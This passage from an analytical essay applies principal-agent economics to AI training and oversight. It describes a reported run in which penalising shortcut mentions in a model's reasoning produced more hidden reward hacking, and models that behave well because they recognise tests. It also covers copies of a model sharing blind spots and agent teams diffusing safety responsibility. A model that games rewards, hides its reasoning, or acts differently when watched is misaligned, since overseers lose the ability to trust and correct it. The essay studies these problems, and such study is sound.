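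A supervisor can also make a good source of information less reliable by basing rewards on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

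If the signs of shortcuts rose in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. A supervisor who counted mentions would have seen them fall from 89 to about 80 and thought that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google took the data from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the reasoning may change more or less in other runs.

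The result resembles the case of the teacher whose school rewarded drill, since the training rewarded the model for what the grader could see. The model's descriptions of its shortcuts had been informative partly because they had not affected its reward.

### No wage, but many copies

An employee needs a wage, can resign, and can lose only a limited amount. A language model has no savings and no other job to go to, so its developer faces no participation constraint and does not have to compensate it for bearing risk. In the hidden-action model, the waiter's $20 rent came from the floor on his pay, and the salesman's extra $16 came from his dislike of risk. Neither cost has a direct counterpart in training a language model, because the developer can assign a score of minus one million as easily as a score of one.

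Mirrlees's extreme penalties work on people because people can respond to a threat that nobody ever carries out, but a score changes a model only after the model has received it. If a grader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting a certain shortcut each time, and the model tries it 500 times during training, there is a 61% chance that the model never incurs the penalty, however large it is. Rare checks with heavy penalties therefore work poorly in training, unless the model has learned about the penalty in some other way, as Højmark's models learned about their graders from documents.

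It is unclear what the principal can offer a model after training. Rauba and colleagues explain incentives with a gold miner who works hard because he gets a bonus when he finds gold, but a trained model has no obvious use for a bonus. They acknowledge that the idea of a contract with an AI system is poorly defined, and they suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of hiring. Concealing dangerous tendencies before release would then be adverse selection, and concealing conduct afterwards would be moral hazard. This gives both terms a meaning for AI systems, but the principal does not promise the model anything by releasing it, so results about the best pay scheme are hard to apply.

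The supervisor of an AI system can copy it, which gives her powers that no employer has. Radner's long reviews separate effort from luck, but few employees repeat a task often enough for such reviews to work. A developer can run 10,000 copies of a model on the same task in a short time. She can also restore a model to an earlier state, change one detail and see what happens. Højmark and colleagues did something like this when they gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about its grader. A restaurant owner who suspects that her waiter behaves well only to earn his bonus cannot run this test, because she cannot copy him and tell each copy something different. A developer who dislikes the result can retrain the model, whereas an employer can do little to change an employee's character.

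All this helps less if a model can tell a test from real work, just as a trial period revealed little about an applicant who knew that the owner was judging him. Højmark and colleagues describe models that chose the user over the grader because they recognised the choice as a test. The researchers used invented documents partly to avoid this, since a preference stated in the instructions is easier to recognise as a test. More test runs reduce the effect of luck but do not correct for behaviour that appears only in tests.

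Copies also tend to fail together. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three. With three copies of one model, the figure may be close to 20%, because the copies may have the same blind spots. On the other hand, a flaw found in one copy is probably present in every copy, and one repair can fix them all, whereas finding one guard asleep tells the warehouse owner little about her other guards. Schemes that compare colleagues or pay them to report each other are doubtful for copies, because identical models may make matching choices without arranging it, as two waiters would have to.

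Supervisors can also lose control of teams of models when there is no conflict of aims. In "Aligning AI Teams" (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of AI agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring a problem or passing it on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. These two remedies made it clearer what the team had to do or who had to do it, without using pay or penalties. People may also check less when they expect others to check, since some Indonesian villagers apparently watched their road less closely when they knew that auditors would come.

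The results about information transfer most easily to agents that are not human. Ashby's and Touchette and Lloyd's limits do not depend on motives, so they apply to programs as fully as to people. Williamson's control loss can also occur without conflicting aims, and a chain of models that summarise each other's summaries can lose information as a chain of managers does. The theory's implications about distorted measures also apply to training models, but what employers pay because workers dislike risk and have limited wealth mostly has no equivalent there.

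### Agents more capable than their principals

Researchers have disagreed for some years about whether the theory predicts anything about very capable AI systems. The economist Robin Hanson argued that research on principals and agents gives little reason to expect more intelligent agents to cause much larger losses. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that its models rarely include an agent far more capable than its principal, so the literature neither supports nor refutes fears about such agents.

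The models in this subject support part of each view. The waiter's rent depends on how strongly a booking indicates effort, and the vagueness of the chef's advice depends on his bias. Neither depends on how clever the agent is. But these models assume that the principal knows all the agent's options, and a more able agent can find others. Suppose a resourceful waiter realises that he can promise the company a discount that the restaurant will have to honour. This takes only $2 worth of effort and gives him a 75% chance of the booking. With the $40 bonus, he expects to gain $28 this way, compared with $20 from honest effort. He therefore offers the discount, even though the owner set the bonus correctly for the options she knew about.

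Selling the booking to the agent would solve the problem, because he would then pay for the discount himself, but a language model cannot pay in advance or bear a loss.

### Whose agent?

An AI system may have to serve several parties, unlike a waiter in a small restaurant, who has one employer. Ferreira distinguishes the owner, who runs the system and can shut it down, from the principal, on whose behalf it acts. If a hospital rents a scheduling program from a software company, the hospital is the principal and can withdraw the program's authority to book appointments, while the company is the owner and can switch it off. Each may know things about the program that the other does not.

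LaCroix adds the people who are affected by a system but have no authority over it, such as the hospital's patients or the residents of a heavily policed district. A system can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm them, so whether it is under control depends on whose control is meant. Common training methods fit a model to people's average preferences, which can hide disagreement among them. If 60 users want answers of 100 words and 40 want answers of 600, the average is 300 words, a length that none of them wanted.

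LaCroix expects the difficulty to grow as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people, because their principals will understand them less and disagree more. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of the easier cases because its objective is narrow and simple to formalise, and few people have conflicting wishes about it. A general-purpose assistant is harder because it may help both a landlord and his tenant, whose interests can conflict.
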